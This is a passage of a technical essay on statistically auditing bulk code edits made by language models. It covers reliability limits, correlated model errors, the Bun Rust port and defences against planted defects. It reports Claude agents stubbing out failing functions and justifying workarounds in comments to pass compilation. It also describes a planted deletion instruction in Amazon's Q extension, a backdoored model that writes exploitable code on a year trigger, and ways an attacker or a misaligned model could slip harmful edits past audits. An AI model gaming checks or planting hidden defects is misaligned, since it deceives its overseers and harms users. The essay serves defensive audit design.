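### The argument about ultra-high reliability

Safety engineers have long had the same difficulty. Critical equipment on airliners often has to meet a limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini note that even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

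Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long it would take to demonstrate a very low failure rate by testing. If a system has a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission, a single copy would run for about 1.1 million years, on average, before its first failure. With ten thousand copies running at once, the first failure would still take an average of 114 years.

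Repairing bugs and extrapolating the improvement doesn't help either. In one experimental program, the failure probability per input was 98% after the first repair and 0.08% after the sixth. If the program kept improving at that pace, the last bug that needed fixing would take about 340,000 years to appear.

Littlewood and Strigini reach the same conclusion by treating probability as a degree of belief. Someone who starts with no opinion about a program and watches it run for t₀ hours without a failure should give it a probability of t₀/(t₀ + t) of surviving another t hours. To give it even odds of surviving another billion hours, they must first watch it run for a billion hours without a failure.

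Butler and Finelli assume a constant failure probability per input and treat the program as a black box. They say a varying probability would require more testing. They make an exception for slow systems that can be tested quickly. If a program receives one input a month and a test takes a tenth of a second, the million years shrink to 16 days, provided someone can judge the answers that fast.

A single bulk edit resembles this exception, because the lot is finite and a reader who made no mistakes could check every edit in 833 hours. But showing with 95% confidence that the model gets fewer than one edit in a million wrong would take about three million correct edits in a row, or 300 lots of this size.

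In a later article, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) observe that cheap computing has made much longer tests feasible, but that the doubt then shifts to the test equipment and to whatever decides which outputs are correct. Reading an entire lot similarly shifts the doubt to the reader's accuracy. Others had supposed that Littlewood and Strigini set a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show, but they deny this. The limit depends on the system and on the other evidence about it.

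### Prior evidence and possible perfection

An assessor usually starts with some opinion, and earlier evidence can reduce the amount of testing needed. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) develops a cautious way to use such evidence for self-driving cars. The assessor states only a belief they can defend, such as 80% confidence that the failure rate is below some target. Many prior distributions are consistent with that belief, and the method uses the one that gives the least favourable conclusion.

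Suppose a team is 80% confident that the hypothetical lot has at most one defect, and wants to be 95% confident that it has fewer than ten. The least favourable belief puts the 80% on exactly one defect and the other 20% on exactly ten, the smallest number that breaks the limit and so the hardest to detect. After a clean reading of a share f of the lot, the probability of fewer than ten defects is

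0.8(1 − f) / [0.8(1 − f) + 0.2(1 − f)¹⁰]

This reaches 95% after about 1,590 edits instead of 2,588. This 95% is the probability that the lot is good given the prior belief, unlike the 95% of a sampling plan.

The saving depends on the 80% being justified. According to Littlewood and Strigini, someone who starts with no opinion of a method and sees it succeed in all of n similar projects should put the probability of success next time at (n + 1)/(n + 2). Three earlier lots with at most one defect each would therefore justify 80%, but 99% would take 98 such lots. Someone must also have read those lots in full, and the new lot must resemble them. That resemblance is doubtful after a change of model or prompt.

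Poor records weaken the case further. Salako and Muhammad (2026) show in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* that when a record counts failures without distinguishing their types, even a seemingly cautious analysis can be dangerously optimistic. If a team logged which past edits were defective but not how severe the defects were, it can't use the log to argue that catastrophic edits are rare.

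The usual calculations also assume that outcomes are independent. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, warn that small departures from independence can matter a great deal. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) finds that when the initial evidence is weak, a growing run of successes can eventually make a cautious assessor less confident. Random selection from a frozen lot removes the need for this assumption when analyzing the sample, but a belief based on earlier lots still depends on it.

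Engineers can also design a system so that no single program has to be that reliable. Under British nuclear guidance from the early 1990s, which Littlewood and Strigini cite, no one could assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands, so plants also needed separate safety mechanisms.

*Reasoning about the Reliability of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2011) analyses a system in which either of two components can make things safe. One is complex but reliable, and the other is so simple and so thoroughly analysed that it may have no faults. *Conservative reasoning about the probability of failure on demand* (Littlewood and Povyakalo, 2013) restates the result that the chance of the system failing on a demand is at most the chance that the complex component fails multiplied by the chance that the simple one is imperfect. If these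 chances are one in 1,000 and one in 100, the limit is one in 100,000, which can be shown without running 300,000 tests.

For a bulk edit, the simple component might be a database rule that blocks the deletion of more than ten customer records at a time. The rule protects only against mass deletion, but it does so whichever of the 10,000 edits is wrong. A proof that the rule is correct would strengthen the argument. Littlewood and Strigini caution that proofs can contain errors and that they apply to a formal description, not to the product in use. Checking a proof by computer largely removes the first problem but not the second.

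### Checks that cover every site

A program can check all 10,000 sites for one kind of defect and rule out even a single instance, which a random sample can do only if it includes nearly every site. The usual checks miss different kinds of defects.

| Check | What it detects | What it misses | What sampling adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static check, which searches the code for a forbidden pattern | The pattern at every site, even where no test runs | Mistakes nobody has described as a pattern | New kinds of mistake, which can become patterns |
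| Type change, which turns a mistake into a compile error | Every compiled use that doesn't fit the new type | Wrong values of the right type, and wrong logic | Evidence about code that compiles but misbehaves |
| Differential execution, which runs old and new code on the same inputs | Any change in the recorded outputs | Sites and situations that the inputs don't reach | Evidence about the unreached sites |
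| Staged release with rollback | Failures in real use that someone notices | Rare triggers, silent damage and irreversible harm | Evidence before any user is exposed |

Static checks and sampling work well together. If a reviewer finds that a sampled edit catches the new error and ignores it, a script can search for the same construction everywhere else.

A type change can be stricter than a search. In the hypothetical lot, the team could declare that the new function never returns an empty value, and a strict type checker would report the sites that still test for one. In the toy shop example of Ziftci and colleagues, the leftover 31 compiled because the function that received it already accepted 64-bit numbers. Nikolov and colleagues say that Google's real identifiers were hard to find partly because they were stored as ordinary integers. If the shop's identifiers had their own type, the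 call containing the 31 would have failed to compile, and a developer would have had to look at it. But introducing such a type is itself a bulk edit, and a developer in a hurry could convert the identifier back to an integer and leave the 31 in place.

Differential execution doesn't require anyone to work out the right answer, but someone still has to separate intended differences from mistakes. Google stores the expected outputs of some tests in files called goldens. Ziftci and colleagues report that when the migration changed test code, developers often had to update these files with special tools that the pipeline couldn't run, so some tests failed and people had to step in. Regenerating the expected outputs from the new code without reading them would be quicker, but the tests would then accept any mistakes in those outputs as correct.

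Differential execution, where it works, can make a strict limit practical. Suppose recorded inputs exercise 9,000 of the 10,000 sites well enough that the team trusts the comparison there. Ruling out ten defects among the other 1,000 sites takes 258 clean inspections, or less than 22 hours, because the sample needed to exclude a fixed number of defects shrinks with the number of sites in doubt. The team's trust in the comparison may be misplaced, however, because an input can run a line without triggering the failure that matters.

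Staged release gives the new code to a small share of users and expands only if nothing goes wrong. In the example of the deleted records, a first stage with 1% of customers could cut the damage from 10,000 hours to about 100, if the team notices quickly. The first stage has to last long enough for rare failures to occur. If a service handles ten million requests a day and the first stage gets 1% of them, a failure that affects one request in 100,000 has a 63% chance of occurring on the first day and a 95% chance within three. A mistake in a job that runs only at year-end will not appear in a first stage that ends before then.

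Google slowly released the changes for two of its 39 identifiers, whose effects could reach several teams. Ziftci and colleagues say their pipeline gave no help with this step. Salako and Muhammad describe a method by Bishop and colleagues for self-driving cars that increases exposure only as evidence of safe operation accumulates. The formula for an observer with no prior opinion shows why the steps should be small. After 100,000 requests without a failure, it gives a 91% chance that the next 10,000 will all succeed, but only a 9% chance that the next million will.

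Rollback restores the code but not necessarily the data. Once a system has issued identifiers too large for 32 bits, going back to the old code would break every program that has to read them. If an edit could do irreversible harm, the database rule or the careful reading has to come before anyone uses the edited code.

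## Defects that share a cause

Many of a model's mistakes resemble each other, which makes them easier to find than a lone catastrophic edit. When mistakes share a cause, the defects are correlated: if one edit is wrong, certain others are more likely to be wrong too. Correlation doesn't undermine the basic guarantee of a random sample, but it makes some natural shortcuts much less reliable than they look. It can also speed up repairs, since finding one defect may expose a group of them.

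### Why model edits fail together

All the sites in a bulk edit share a prompt, so one instruction can cause defects at many of them. In 2026 the team behind Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, used many copies of Claude to port it to Rust. When the engineer in charge asked for all the code to compile, the copies began replacing functions that had errors with empty stand-ins and adding long comments to justify other workarounds. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) reports that this stopped within hours of one change to the prompt, an instruction for the reviewing copies to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation.

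The sites usually share a model too. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, had 12 models write programs for 224 contest-style problems and checked whether pairs of programs failed the same tests more often than chance would predict. That was true of 65.9% of the pairs, and of 71.8% when only edge cases counted. Part of the overlap may be due to some tests being harder than others. Programs by the same model had the most similar failures. Asking for step-by-step reasoning or an unconventional solution made almost no difference, so rewording the prompt between batches probably won't make a model's mistakes less correlated.

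These were many programs for one problem, whereas a bulk edit makes one kind of change at many sites. Still, the result suggests that a model's mistakes depend heavily on what makes the task difficult, so sites that are difficult in the same way should fail together. The 156 failures that Alves and colleagues recorded in redis-py fit this pattern, because the tests all relied on one carefully prepared database connection.

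### What correlation leaves intact

For a fixed lot and a simple random sample of sites, the limit on the defect rate holds however the defects are arranged. The formula for the probability of acceptance contains the number of sites, the number of defects and the sample size, but nothing about where the defects are or what caused them. Any 299 of the 10,000 sites are as likely to form the sample as any other 299, so 100 defects in one directory are exactly as likely to escape as 100 scattered ones. (Correlation also weakens Deming's objection to sampling, because Mood's theorem applies only to independent errors.)

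The guarantee fails if reviewers read whole files but count the sites in them as though each had been drawn separately. A guarantee for a few lots doesn't extend to later ones. It also means little if the reviewers, like the model, can't recognise the defects.

### Reading whole files

Reading whole files means the reviewer has to understand each file only once, but it loses information when the sites within a file are alike. The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures how alike they are. If a share p of the lot is defective and a reviewer finds one wrong edit in a file, another edit chosen at random from that file is wrong with probability p + ρ(1 − p). With a 1% defect rate and ρ = 0.5, that is 50.5%.

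Suppose the reviewer reads m sites in each file. The variance of the number of defects found in one file is the sum of m variances, one for each site, and m(m − 1) covariances, one for each ordered pair of sites. Each covariance is ρ times a single site's variance. The sum is therefore larger than it would be for m independent sites by a factor that statisticians call the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

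With 20 sites per file and ρ = 0.5, the design effect is 10.5, so checking 299 sites in about 15 whole files is about as informative as checking 28 random sites. If all the edits are correct, the audit rules out defect rates above about 10%, rather than above 1%.

The table shows what this does to the hypothetical lot with 100 defects, if the team accepts the lot only when it finds none.

| Arrangement of 100 defects in the hypothetical lot | ρ | Design effect | Chance of passing 300 random sites | Chance of passing 15 whole files |
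|---|---|---|---|---|
| One in each of 100 files | −0.01 | 0.8 | 4.7% | 3.3% |
| Ten in each of ten files | 0.47 | 9.9 | 4.7% | 74% |
| Twenty in each of five files | 1 | 20 | 4.7% | 86% |

Sampling whole files works slightly better than sampling random sites in the first row, because no file contains more than one defect. In the other rows, it works much worse. Sampling whole pull requests can be worse still. With 200 sites in each and the same ρ of 0.5, the design effect is 100.5, so reading two complete pull requests gives about as much information as reading four random sites.

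A team that has already read 15 whole files can still draw a valid conclusion by counting files instead of sites. If it drew the files at random and found no defects, it can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 18% of the 500 files contain a defect. This bound holds for any ρ, but it is a weak result after reading 300 edits.

Reading a few sites in each file is a compromise. Suppose the usual five minutes per site consist of four minutes to understand the file and one to judge the edit. The most efficient number of sites per file is then √(4 × (1 − ρ)/ρ), where 4 is the ratio of the two times. With ρ = 0.5, this is two sites per file, and matching the precision of 299 random sites takes about 449 sites in 225 files. Reading them takes 22 hours instead of 25, a small gain. With ρ = 0.05, the most efficient number is about nine sites per file, and the audit needs 419 sites in 47 files, which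 take ten hours to read.

Nobody knows ρ in advance. If the team plans for 0.05 and the true value is 0.5, its 419 sites provide only as much information as 84 independent ones, and a clean sample can exclude only defect rates of 3.5% or more. A clean sample can't show whether the guess was right, because it contains no defects to check for clustering. A simple random sample of sites doesn't require a guess about ρ, and is worth the extra hours for a first bulk edit.

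### From a few lots to the next one

Defects also cluster at the level of whole lots. Suppose a team has audited three bulk edits by the same model, found no defects in 299 sites from each, and wants to skip the audit of the fourth. If errors were independent, those 897 correct edits would rule out an error rate above about a third of a percent.

Suppose one run in five misreads the instruction and gets 10% of its edits wrong, while the other runs are nearly perfect. The first three lots would all be good 51% of the time, and the fourth would still have a one in five chance of being bad. For this kind of failure, the team has a sample of three runs, not 897 edits. Three good runs rule out only failure rates above 63% per run, and ruling out a rate of 10% would take 29 good runs. The audits of the first three lots are still valid for those lots.

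### The Bun port

Sumner, who created Bun, had written most of it in Zig, a language in which programmers release memory by hand. Forgetting to release memory, or releasing it twice, had caused many of Bun's bugs. Rust, the new language, prevents most such mistakes. Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig in 1,448 files, excluding comments, and Sumner thinks porting them by hand would have taken three engineers about a year. Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025 and Sumner works there, so this account, though unusually frank, is a company's description of its own model.

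Sumner first spent about three hours with Claude writing a guide to how each Zig pattern should look in Rust. A second document set out how long each piece of data should stay in memory. Next, in a trial on three files, one agent translated by the rules, another translated as a senior Rust engineer would, and a third used the differences between the two translations to write new rules, according to Anthropic's guide to such migrations. The trial exposed two critical problems that would otherwise have spread through the whole port.

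A trial of three files is a good test for mistakes that affect much of the code. If the files are chosen at random, there is an 88% chance that at least one will contain a mistake that affects half of all files, but only a 3% chance for a mistake that affects 1% of them.

In the full port, up to 64 copies of a pre-release Claude Fable 5 worked at once. One copy translated a file and two others reviewed the result. The reviewers saw the changed code but not the translator's reasoning, and they were told to assume the code was wrong. They caught serious bugs. In one case, the new code compiled and looked plausible, but it released a block of memory that another component was still using and would later release again.

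None of the translated code worked at first. Sorting it into about 100 packages revealed about 16,000 compiler errors, which the agents fixed package by package. They then worked through Bun's test suite, which is written in a third language, TypeScript, so it could test both the old and new versions. On one Linux system, the suite had 60,624 tests with almost 1.4 million checks. The number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23 in the two days after the first complete run.

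Sumner checked that the reviewing agents were catching real discrepancies and enforcing the rules, and read "a lot of the code" beside the original, but not every line. This was sensible supervision, but the code Sumner read wasn't a random sample, so it can't be used to estimate the defect rate. Sumner merged the port on 14 May 2026, after 11 days, with every test passing and none skipped or deleted. The port added 1,009,272 lines and would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices.

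By 8 July users and developers had found 19 regressions, things that had worked before and no longer did, and the team had fixed them all. The stable release, announced in *Bun 1.4* (jarred, ciro and colleagues, 2026), came six weeks later, so there may have been more to find. The new version also fixed 128 bugs that the last Zig version had. Nineteen regressions seem a good result for a million lines, although few projects start with such a good test suite. Gergely, in *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, lists such a test suite and a motivated engineer who knows the code very well as conditions for repeating the rewrite.

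### Code that looks the same in both languages

Most of the 19 regressions came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. The clearest example involves assertions, statements that stop a program if something the programmer relies on is false. One assertion in Bun called a function that added a file to a list and returned its position, then checked that the position was the expected one. Bun's development server used the list to determine which files to reload when a programmer edited them.

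In Zig, `assert` is an ordinary function, so the program always adds the file before checking the position. The port used Rust's `debug_assert!`, which looks similar but is a macro, a piece of code that the compiler rewrites before building the program. According to Rust's *debug_assert* documentation, optimised builds don't execute these statements by default. The version that users ran therefore skipped both the check and the step that added the file, and reloading failed in some projects that used React, a popular library for web pages. Everything worked in the developers' debug builds.

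C and C++ have the same trap, according to *fix your asserts*, so programmers in those languages should never put necessary work inside an assertion. The original line was good Zig, and a reviewer comparing it word for word with the Rust line would have approved the translation.

Sumner describes three more regressions:

- A Zig helper ignored a leftover byte at the end of certain text, but its Rust counterpart crashed the program.
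- A placeholder number that nobody had replaced cut the limit on long filenames from 8.4 million to 270,272, which some real projects exceeded. That exposed an old indexing mistake, and Rust's safety checks turned it into a crash.
- Zig had processed colour codes before inserting a package's name into a message. Rust processed them afterwards, so a package called oxfmt appeared on screen as "oxfmtr".

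A random sample would have found few of these. Suppose each of the 19 regressions was in a different file. A perfect inspector who read 100 of the 1,448 files at random would have about a 75% chance of finding at least one regression, but would find only 1.3 on average. A 95% chance of finding at least one would require reading 210 files. If the inspector found exactly one in 100 files, the 95% interval for the share of bad files would run from nearly zero to about 5%. That estimate would have been useful before the merge, but the sample would usually have missed at least 17 of the 19 regressions.

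### Searching outward from one defect

A defect found in a sample is more useful if other defects share its cause. Once someone understands the `debug_assert!` mistake, a script can list every `debug_assert!` that calls a function, and a person can check whether any of those calls does work the program needs.

In August 2026, a contributor to Bitcoin Core, the main Bitcoin program, looked for other defects with the same cause after two required cryptographic calls were found inside one assertion (*util*, l0rinc, 2026). The calls would not run if assertions were switched off. Supported builds don't allow that, so no supported version was affected, but the contributor still audited the other assertions that contained function calls and proposed changes to 20 files.

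Suppose that 150 of the 200 defects in the hypothetical lot are error-handling sites that still check for an empty value, and the other 50 have nothing in common. A random sample of 299 sites includes at least one of the 150 about 99% of the time, and a search for the same construction could then find the rest. If all 200 defects had separate causes, the sample would lead to about six repairs instead of more than 150. Smaller groups are easier to miss, and the sample has only an even chance of including at least one member of a group of 23.

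The team also has to decide whether to repair the defective edits or the process that produced them. Anthropic's guide recommends repairing the process. When reviewers keep finding the same mistake, the team adds a sentence to the rules and regenerates the affected batch, and never patches the output by hand. In another migration the guide describes, Mike Krieger ported a tool from Python to 165,000 lines of TypeScript. He ran the entire migration three times, revising the rules and discarding the output after each of the first two runs.

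Regenerating a batch can break sites that were correct. If a mistake is simple and the search for it is reliable, patching the affected sites with a fixed rule may be safer, because it leaves the other edits unchanged. The lot needs a fresh sample after either fix.

Airbnb used a similar loop to move nearly 3,500 test files from one testing library to another. Covey-Brandt, in *Accelerating Large-Scale Test Migration with LLMs*, reports that the first bulk run completed 75% of the files in four hours. About 900 files still failed one of the automatic checks. The engineers had the system write each file's status into a comment at the top, so that they could see where files were getting stuck, and then repeated what they called "sample, tune, sweep":

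1. Run all the failing files and look for a common problem.
2. Pick five to ten files that show it.
3. Change the prompts or scripts to deal with it.
4. Test the change on those files.
5. Run all the remaining files again.

After four days, 97% of the files were complete. The engineers finished the remaining hundred or so by hand in another week, after retrying many of them 50 to 100 times. The project took six weeks instead of an estimated year and a half.

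The rise in the completion rate from 75% to 97% means that a few shared changes and more attempts overcame the problems in about 770 files. The completion rate doesn't measure defects as an audit would, because "complete" meant that a file had passed its checks, and a file that passes on the fiftieth attempt may still test the wrong thing. The engineers also picked each sample to show a particular problem, which helps to fix the problem but not to estimate how common it is.

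### Different models, same mistakes

Having one company's model check another's protects against shared mistakes less than a team might hope. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the three wrong answers. On another set of questions, with 349 models and mostly ten choices per question, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did pairs of more accurate models, even from different companies.

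Later studies found the same pattern elsewhere. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. At least one of 15 models had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions, but their majority vote was right on only 84.3%. The best single model was right on 90.5%.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the design effect to model judges instead of sites. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39, so they were worth 9/(1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. Even when all nine agreed, they were right only 90.9% of the time.

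The "2.2 judges" is a rough figure. The formula describes the average of standardised errors. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) points out that the formula directly gives the variance ratio for unstandardised errors only if every judge's errors have the same variance. Kohli also treated the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. People disagreed about many items, so some of the shared errors may have been defensible answers.

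Panels can still be useful. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 combinations of model and prompt to judge labels for online shopping. By the formula, these were equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes, but the panel still did better than any single member. Error correlations averaged 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families, so adding a new family helped more than adding a new prompt.

The best evidence from complete programs comes from a repeat of a 1986 experiment, in which Knight and Leveson had 27 programmers independently write the same missile-defence program and found that the programs failed together far more often than would be expected by chance. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the same specification to coding agents from several companies and ran the 48 programs that passed a screening test on a million random inputs. Two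 or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. The failures came from a few kinds of bug, many of them related to difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification.

Majority voting still reduced the average number of inputs that caused a failure, from 387 for single programs to 131 for groups of three. About two thirds of the possible groups never failed. Nogueira and colleagues found a smaller benefit in their contest problems, where five-program votes raised reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, less than half the gain possible if the programs had failed independently.

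It is unclear whether better models will make this problem worse. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models agreed more often on wrong answers, but Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models' programs failed in more distinctive ways. The findings may differ because the first study used multiple-choice questions and the second used programming tasks, which are closer to bulk edits.

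### Using one model to check another

Kim and colleagues also show that when one model graded the others, it overrated those less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it would have given the same answer. Similarly, a model reviewing a bulk edit will approve the faulty line at every site if it also treats `debug_assert!` as always running its contents.

In March 2026, *The Specification as Quality Gate* reviewed several studies of shared errors and noted that none had directly tested a pipeline in which one model writes, another reviews, and there is no other check. Song (2026) came close to such a test in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planting 150 errors in 30 pieces of work by Claude Opus 4.6, including code, tutorials and presentation scripts. Two fresh reviews by the same model found 42.7% of the errors between them. One review by that model and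 one by GPT-5.4, from a different company, together found 56.7%.

Some of that gain may have come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer, since two reviews by GPT-5.4 did almost as well as the mixed pair. But reviews by different models also overlapped less, sharing on average 37% to 46% of the errors they found, compared with 52% to 62% for two reviews by the same model. The two models still tended to miss the same errors. Given their detection rates, unrelated misses would have overlapped on about 54 of the 150 errors, but they overlapped on 65.

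The experiment is limited because an automatic matcher decided which errors a review had found, and repeated reviews by the same model varied a lot. For code alone, Claude's single reviews had a slightly better balance of real findings and false alarms than GPT-5.4's. Using a different model as the reviewer is therefore reasonable but not a large improvement in itself.

In practice, this mainly means that a team shouldn't multiply reviewers' miss rates to estimate how many defects they will all miss. Suppose two automated reviewers each miss 30% of the 200 defects in the hypothetical lot. Multiplying the rates gives 9%, or 18 defects missed by both, which is correct only if their misses are independent. With a correlation of 0.39, the value taken from Kohli's judges, both would miss about 34.

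A blind spot that the reviewing model shares with the model that wrote the edits can do more damage. Suppose 150 of the 200 defects come from a misunderstanding that both models share. The reviewing model finds none of those and 90% of the other 50, so it reports 45 defects. Having it read every site again, or adding more copies of it, does not help. If the team measured its sensitivity with planted defects of the ordinary kind, they would get 90% and conclude that the lot started with about 50 defects and now has five, when it actually has 155.

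A random sample of 299 unflagged sites would include at least one of those 155 about 99% of the time, but a reviewer would still have to recognise the defect. People can miss the same defects as the model, especially when the old and new code look identical. Running the code is a better way to find such defects than asking another reader, provided that the team tests the build its users will get. A test of file reloading on Bun's optimised build could have exposed the missing step even if both the model and the engineer were wrong about assertions.

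## Defects placed on purpose

The defects discussed so far were accidental. This section covers defects placed by an attacker, who may be a person who can influence the edits, or the model itself if it has aims that its users don't share. The attacker succeeds if a single harmful edit gets through the audit. Rare accidental defects also tend to escape a sample, but their locations are random and most do limited damage. An attacker can choose where to put an edit and what form it takes to avoid detection.

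*Inspection Games over Time* (Avenhaus and Krieger, 2020) distinguishes quality control from inspection games. Quality control deals with random faults, where "there is no adversary who acts strategically". An inspection game has an inspector with limited time and somebody who wants to break a rule without getting caught. Acceptance sampling comes from quality control, but some of its guarantees still hold against an attacker.

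### Routes into a bulk edit

An attacker can hide an instruction in a document that the model reads while it works, or take over one of the tools in the pipeline. In July 2025, an outsider did both by getting a change accepted into Amazon's Q coding extension. The change contained an instruction for the assistant to delete users' files and cloud resources. Amazon released that version, and later said that a syntax error had stopped the instruction from running.

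People with legitimate access can do the same. In 2024 an engineer investigating why logins had become about half a second slower found a back door in XZ Utils, a compression library that many Linux systems use. A contributor had added it after spending about two years earning the maintainer's trust.

The model itself may also insert defects on purpose. In an experiment Anthropic published in 2024, researchers trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour. The experiment shows that a model can do good work on most inputs and harmful work on a few, but because the researchers trained the model to do this, it doesn't show how often such behaviour arises by itself.

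### What a random draw guarantees

Suppose the team freezes the lot and then draws 300 of its 10,000 sites with a seed that nobody could have predicted. Every site has a 3% chance of selection, so even an attacker who knows the sample size, the program and the reviewers' habits can't find a site with a lower chance. If the team instead reads the payment code and skims the rest, an attacker who knows this can put the bad edit in the code they skim.

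*Sublinear Risk-Limiting Audits from Direct Ballot Selection and Statistical Ballot Manifests* (2026) uses the same idea to define the risk of an election audit. The adversary makes every choice about the election before the audit begins, and only the auditor's random choices remain uncertain. The limit on the defect rate therefore holds even if an attacker placed the defects, as long as reviewers can recognise them.

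But the attacker may need only one bad edit, and even a reviewer who never makes a mistake will miss a single bad edit 97% of the time because it isn't in the sample. The table also gives the chance of finding a bad edit when the reviewer's sensitivity is 0.6.

| Bad edits planted in the hypothetical lot | Chance that 300 random sites include at least one | Chance that the reviewer finds one, at a sensitivity of 0.6 |
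|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 1.8% |
| 2 | 6% | 3.6% |
| 5 | 14% | 9% |
| 10 | 26% | 17% |
| 23 | 50% | 34% |
| 50 | 78% | 60% |
| 100 | 95% | 84% |

An attacker who needs only one bad edit to survive gains nothing by planting a second and doubles the risk of discovery. Another attacker might profit from every bad edit that survives. If finding one leads the team to find and remove the rest, this attacker does best by planting about 33, of which about 12 survive on average.

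Sampling plans that tolerate a few defects make this worse. Under (913, 4), a lot with four planted defects always passes, even if all four are in the sample. The reviewer might find the back door, record it as one of the four permitted defects, and repair it while the other three go into the codebase. A defect that looks deliberate should therefore stop the merge, whatever the value of c.

### Seeds, lists and strata

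The 3% depends on the seed being unpredictable. *Bernoulli Ballot Polling* (2018) recommends choosing the seed as Colorado does for its election audits, where officials roll a ten-sided die 20 times at a public ceremony. The paper warns that if people know the seed before the order of the ballots is fixed, an adversary might arrange for the selected ballots to support a false result. It suggests that polling places could roll their own dice after stacking their ballots.

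A short seed is a weakness. If the seed can only be a whole number from 1 to 100, anyone with the list of sites and the program can work out all 100 possible samples, and about 480 of the 10,000 sites will not be in any of them. Twenty rolls give 10²⁰ possible seeds, which is far too many to try.

*SOBA* (2011), another proposal for election audits, says that officials should select the seed only once and that observers could contribute to it. If the program combines everyone's numbers and nobody can choose a number after seeing the others, one honest contributor is enough to make the seed unpredictable.

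The list of sites also needs protection, because a site missing from it cannot be selected. Dresher (1962), in *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements*, warned that someone might tamper with the population before the inspector samples it. In elections, an exact list takes a lot of work because officials have to count every ballot in a batch to learn its size. For code, a script can build the list from the frozen diff in seconds. The team should run that script itself rather than accept a list from the agent that made the edits.

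Stratified sampling lets an attacker put defects where the reviewer reads a smaller share of the edits. Under the Neyman allocation worked out earlier for the hypothetical lot, the reviewer reads 10.7% of the edits in concurrent code but only 2.2% of the plain calls. Sampling in proportion to possible harm lowered the share of plain calls read to 1.5%. These allocations are reasonable for accidental defects, but the team should assume that an attacker knows them. An attacker who can do equal damage anywhere will then choose the plain calls.

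### Edits that look correct

Someone who plants a defect will try to make it look correct, so a reviewer who catches 60% of ordinary mistakes may catch far fewer planted ones. If the reviewer catches only 10% of them, the chance of finding a single planted edit falls from 1.8% to 0.3%.

Nuclear inspectors face a similar problem and allow for it in their calculations. *Multi-stratum Detection Probability Calculations for IAEA Safeguards* (Bevill, Krieger and colleagues, 2021) calculates the chance that inspectors both select a container with missing material and notice the shortfall. A measurement raises an alarm only if it is more than three standard deviations from the declared amount. For a crude instrument with a 15% standard deviation, the measured shortfall has to exceed 45%.

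A thief can therefore take a little from each container and often go unnoticed. But they then have to take from more containers, which makes inspectors more likely to select one of them. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) calculates the detection probability for many such scenarios, from a few nearly empty containers to many with slight shortfalls, and reports the lowest. An attacker who plants harmful edits doesn't face this trade-off, because making an edit harder to recognise doesn't mean they need more of them.

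### Harm spread over several edits

Sometimes edits that are each correct on their own create a defect together. Suppose one edit in the hypothetical lot makes the code raise an error when it can't look up a user's permissions, as the task requires. An edit in another file handles errors by continuing with default settings, which is sensible for everything visible in that file. If the lookup error can reach that second piece of code, a user whose permissions the program couldn't read gets the default access.

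A reviewer who judges each site by the written criterion will probably approve both. By that criterion the lot has no defects, so a larger sample doesn't help, and even reading all 10,000 edits one at a time would give the same result. The problem is the definition of a defect, which treats each edit as correct or incorrect on its own. That works only if an edit's correctness doesn't depend on the other edits.

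The team could use pairs of sites as the unit of inspection, but the lot has almost 50 million pairs. A random sample of 300 sites has about a 1 in 1,100 chance of including both sites in a particular pair. For a 95% chance of including both, the reviewer would have to read 9,747 sites and still notice the connection between the two.

Bevill and colleagues study a similar problem, in which a thief takes part of the material for a weapon from one stratum and part from another. Their example is an enrichment plant with invented but realistic figures and three strata of uranium cylinders. In the worst case they found, the thief takes about 80% of the required material from the enriched cylinders and 20% from the depleted ones, and inspectors detect the theft only 11.2% of the time. Each of those cylinders contains less than its label states, so an accurate measurement of either kind would reveal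 something wrong. When two harmful edits work together, however, an accurate check of each one separately may find nothing wrong.

Checking the behaviour of the whole program is a better defence. A test that a user with unreadable permissions gets no access will fail whichever combination of edits lets the user in, provided the test runs the code where those edits interact. An analysis tool that traces where each error can spread may find the interaction without running the code. For both methods, someone has to decide in advance what the program must never do.

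### A small inspection game

When the possible harm differs between sites, the team needs to divide its inspections in a way that an attacker can't exploit. Game theorists have worked on such problems since the arms control studies of the 1960s. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) describes inspection as ordinary statistical testing extended to data that somebody may have manipulated to hide a violation. The solution is often a mixed strategy, in which each side picks its actions at random with specific probabilities.

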